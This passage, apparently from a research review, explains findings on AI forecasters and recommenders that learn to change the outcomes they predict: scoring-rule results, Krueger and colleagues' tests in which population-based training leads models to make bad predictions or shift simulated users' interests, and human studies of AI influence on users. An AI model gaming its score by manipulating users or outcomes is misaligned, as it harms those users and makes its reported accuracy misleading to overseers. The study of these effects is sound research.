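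For yes-or-no events, a specially designed scoring rule can make the error as small as one likes. But the rule must then penalize mistakes near some probabilities far more than equal mistakes near others, so an AI trained with it might predict badly where the penalties are small. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every response of a given strength.

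Oesterheld and colleagues suggest training the system to match the outcomes that its previous forecasts produced, without rewarding it for changing those outcomes. Ordinary retraining does this. If it converges, the forecasts come true, and the system hasn't selected a fixed point to improve its score. But in the bank run, the starting point would then determine whether the chance of failure was 10% or 90%.

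These results are about an ideal forecaster, and Oesterheld and colleagues did not train an AI system to see whether it would behave this way. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike did train learning algorithms, in small artificial settings, for *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020). In one test, an algorithm repeatedly predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero in the next round. So a bad prediction in one round makes the next round easier.

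Ordinary training passed this test by learning to predict zero. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which trains many copies of a model and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the algorithm often learned to make the bad prediction instead. Copies that happened to make it had easier numbers to predict, so they scored better and were copied more often, even though none had planned ahead.

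In another test, an algorithm lost half a point immediately by cooperating and gained a full point in the next round. The algorithm's objective counted only the immediate reward, so it should never have cooperated. Population-based training again led to cooperation. Q-learning, a standard method that involves no selection among copies, also led to cooperation in three of five runs. Because Q-learning usually repeated its last action, it tended to be cooperating when the reward for earlier cooperation arrived, and it wrongly attributed that reward to the current action.

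Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site that predicts which articles users will click on. Showing people an article made them more interested in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw visited less often. Population-based training made the predictions more accurate, but it also changed users' interests more and the mix of users faster. Among models with the same accuracy, population-based training caused larger changes only when accuracy was above 60%, perhaps because weaker models couldn't exploit these changes. The simulation shows that a different training method can increase such changes even if the stated goal stays the same, but it can't show how much a real news site changes its readers, because the researchers programmed the users to change.

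One possible fix is to keep moving the models between separate copies of the environment, so that when one model makes its environment easier, another model benefits. This mostly worked in the two small tests but not on the simulated news site.

Similar concerns apply to chatbots that learn to please their users. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns, without experimental evidence, that a personalised model might gradually shift what its users want in commercially or politically useful directions.

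Experiments with people show that AI can change its users' behavior, but they don't show that a system has learned to do this to raise its score. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), participants chose between taking one box and taking two, and after each of five rounds they saw the AI's prediction, their own choice and the result. When the AI always predicted two boxes, its accuracy rose over time because more participants took two boxes. Someone who tracked only accuracy could have mistaken this change in the participants for an improvement in the AI.

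In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked 992 people to seek advice from a language model every day for five days. Some used an ordinary model, while others used one that drew on their earlier conversations or on a survey they had filled in. People's interactions with the model changed in several ways over the five days, mainly because of repeated use rather than personalisation. The study compared ways of giving a model information about its users, so it doesn't show what would happen if developers trained a model on how users react over time.
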